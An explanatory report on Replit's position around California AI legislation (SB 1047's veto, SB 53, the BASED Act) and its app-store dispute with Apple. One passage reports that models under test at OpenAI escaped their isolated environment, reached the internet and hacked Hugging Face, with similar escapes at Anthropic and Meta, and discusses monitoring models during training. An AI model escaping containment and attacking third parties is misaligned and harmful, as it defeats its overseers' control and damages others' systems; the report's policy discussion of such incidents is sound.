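Y Combinator took Replit into its startup programme in 2018. In April 2023 Replit announced a $97.4 million funding round led by a16z's growth fund, with Y Combinator also investing. Both firms therefore had a financial interest in Replit's success and easy access to its management.

Those ties don't establish Replit's position on the bill. An investor with hundreds of companies argues for its portfolio as a whole, including companies with more reason than Replit to worry about the bill's thresholds. A chief executive can also disagree with a shareholder or stay out of a legislative fight.

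In April 2026 a16z posted an interview with Masad from another podcast. The page for a16z's *Replit's CEO on Vibe Coding, Wealth Building* (2026) describes him as arguing that AI represents "empowerment rather than existential risk". That puts Masad closer to the bill's opponents on how dangerous AI is. The interview is weak evidence of his view on SB 1047, though, because it appeared more than 18 months after the veto, and people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction can still support testing it for cyberattack risks.

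### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size and cost to decide what to regulate. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

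That last complaint misdescribes the bill, whose duties applied to training and releasing a model. A developer would have had to test the model for catastrophic uses regardless of what customers wanted it for. The point about small models is stronger, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger general one, and SB 1047 would not have covered it.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", provided it rested on evidence. He had also signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days.

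The veto message mentions neither open-source software nor startups. Of Y Combinator's four complaints, only the one about thresholds clearly matches anything in it. But Newsom began by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation, so the economic argument may have influenced him in a general form. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the bill's failure. The message can neither confirm nor rule this out, because a governor's stated reasons may differ from his actual ones.

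Wiener called the veto a setback that left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised this criticism while there was time to amend the text. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom's objection was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. But the natural remedy would then have been to add rules for dangerous small models, and the veto instead left large models without rules.

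In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the reasoning behind the veto would lead to worse policy. If developers may build unsafe models, the state can only try to restrict how people use them, and he saw no way to enforce such restrictions. Opponents of the bill were happier with the veto, and in 2026 Tan still argued in *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech* that SB 1047 "would have chilled AI development across the state".

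### What the veto's reasoning could mean for Replit

A law based on Newsom's criteria could suit Replit less well than the bill he rejected. Such a law might place duties on any AI system that handles sensitive data or makes critical decisions, whatever its training cost. Replit's agent writes software for customers, and some of that software will store medical records or process payments. The state could hold the customer, Replit or both responsible under such a law. If a coding agent wiped out a clinic's patient records, the damage would be far below SB 1047's $500 million mark, but a rule about sensitive data would address that kind of failure.

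Newsom did not propose such a rule, so it is only a possible consequence of his argument. Still, several founders who signed the veto letter had asked for regulation of uses instead of models, and many of them ran application companies.

### SB 53 and its first year

The next major safety law, Wiener's SB 53, again focused on the largest developers. Newsom signed it, as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety frameworks. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Newsom thus accepted training compute as a trigger a year after criticising it. But SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, with no general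 duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

Supporters of the August 2025 draft presented its focus on large companies as a strength. Encode (2025), one of the groups that backed it, stressed that any later change to the definition could cover only "well-resourced large developers" at the frontier. The draft also revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047, for startups and academics.

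SB 53 does not cover Replit because the company has not trained a frontier model, and SB 1047 would not have covered it for the same reason. The a16z page lists Replit's annual revenue as $250 million, half of SB 53's revenue threshold, but exceeding that threshold would not bring Replit under the law unless it also trained a frontier model.

The law mostly exempts startups, so its first year reveals little about burdens on small developers and cannot test the prediction by SB 1047's critics that safety duties would crush startups. Which companies the law should cover remains an open question. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, list this choice among the early decisions that will shape it. They also note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a poor choice in California could spread.

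Small developers can also face burdens before any law applies to them. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) describes recent Californian bills whose drafters had assumed that one company controls a product from start to finish, which is often untrue of open-source software. Developers noticed the problem and got the bills changed without defeating their safety aims. But Slater points out that this took technical and legal expertise, which a small project may not have. A revenue threshold doesn't remove the need for that expertise.

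SB 53's first serious test came from large companies. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered the law's disclosure rules.

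In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

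Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have kept to the original bill. Wiener has a point, since SB 1047's duties would have begun before training. But those duties might not have prevented the escapes, because a company can follow a protocol and still overlook a flaw in its test environment.

Anthropic, which supplies the models behind Replit's agent, went further in October and told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction. If a court blocked a model that Replit's agent used, Replit would have to switch to another.

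### The BASED Act and Apple's dispute with Replit

In March 2026 Wiener and Y Combinator, who had been on opposite sides over SB 1047, announced a bill together. SB 1074, known as the BASED Act, would have barred digital platforms worth more than $1 trillion, with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States, from favouring their own products over competitors'. According to Tan, it would have banned them from promoting their own products in search results, using sellers' private data to build rival products, and making access to a marketplace depend on buying other services. Consumers, businesses and the Attorney General could have sued.

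Tan said the two positions were consistent, because overbearing regulation and dominant companies can both shut startups out of a market. Olle, whose organisation had sponsored SB 1047, was now on Tan's side. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both of Wiener's bills, and in April CalChamber (2026) called SB 1074 a confusing attempt to legislate the design of technology platforms.

Semafor noted that on the day the bill was announced, The Information reported that Apple was blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode, another app for building software from plain-English descriptions. Apple objected to Replit showing newly generated apps inside its own app. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), Apple cited a long-standing rule against apps that download or run code that changes what they do. Replit expected Apple to approve its update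 if the generated apps opened in an external browser. Replit had not updated its iPhone app since January and had slipped from first to third among free developer tools in Apple's store.

Tan used Replit as an example of why California needed the BASED Act. The case doesn't clearly fall under the three bans he listed, since Apple's objection concerned app review. A court might have applied the bill's broader aim of stopping platforms from favouring themselves, because Apple makes a competing programming tool, Xcode. But Apple would have answered that its rule also protects users from unreviewed software and applies to every app.

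*What They Are Saying*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published the day after the announcement, collects endorsements from the chief executive of Yelp, a partner at the venture firm Initialized Capital, and Tan, among others. Neither Masad nor anyone else from Replit appears in it. No comment by Masad on the act has come to light, even though it bore more directly on Replit's business than SB 1047 did.

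The antitrust bill stalled on 20 April, when a Senate committee split 3–3. Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026) reports that Apple had compared it to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which Apple blames for weaker products and new privacy risks. Wiener said he would try again.

Replit settled its dispute with Apple without the law. On 15 May Masad wrote on X, "We worked things out with Apple", and thanked the customers and creators who had helped. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* reports that neither company said whether Replit had changed its previews.

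Newsom signed a different competition bill on 30 September 2026. It lets the Attorney General and district attorneys sue individual businesses over anticompetitive conduct, though CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reports that some of its biggest supporters considered it a hollow victory.
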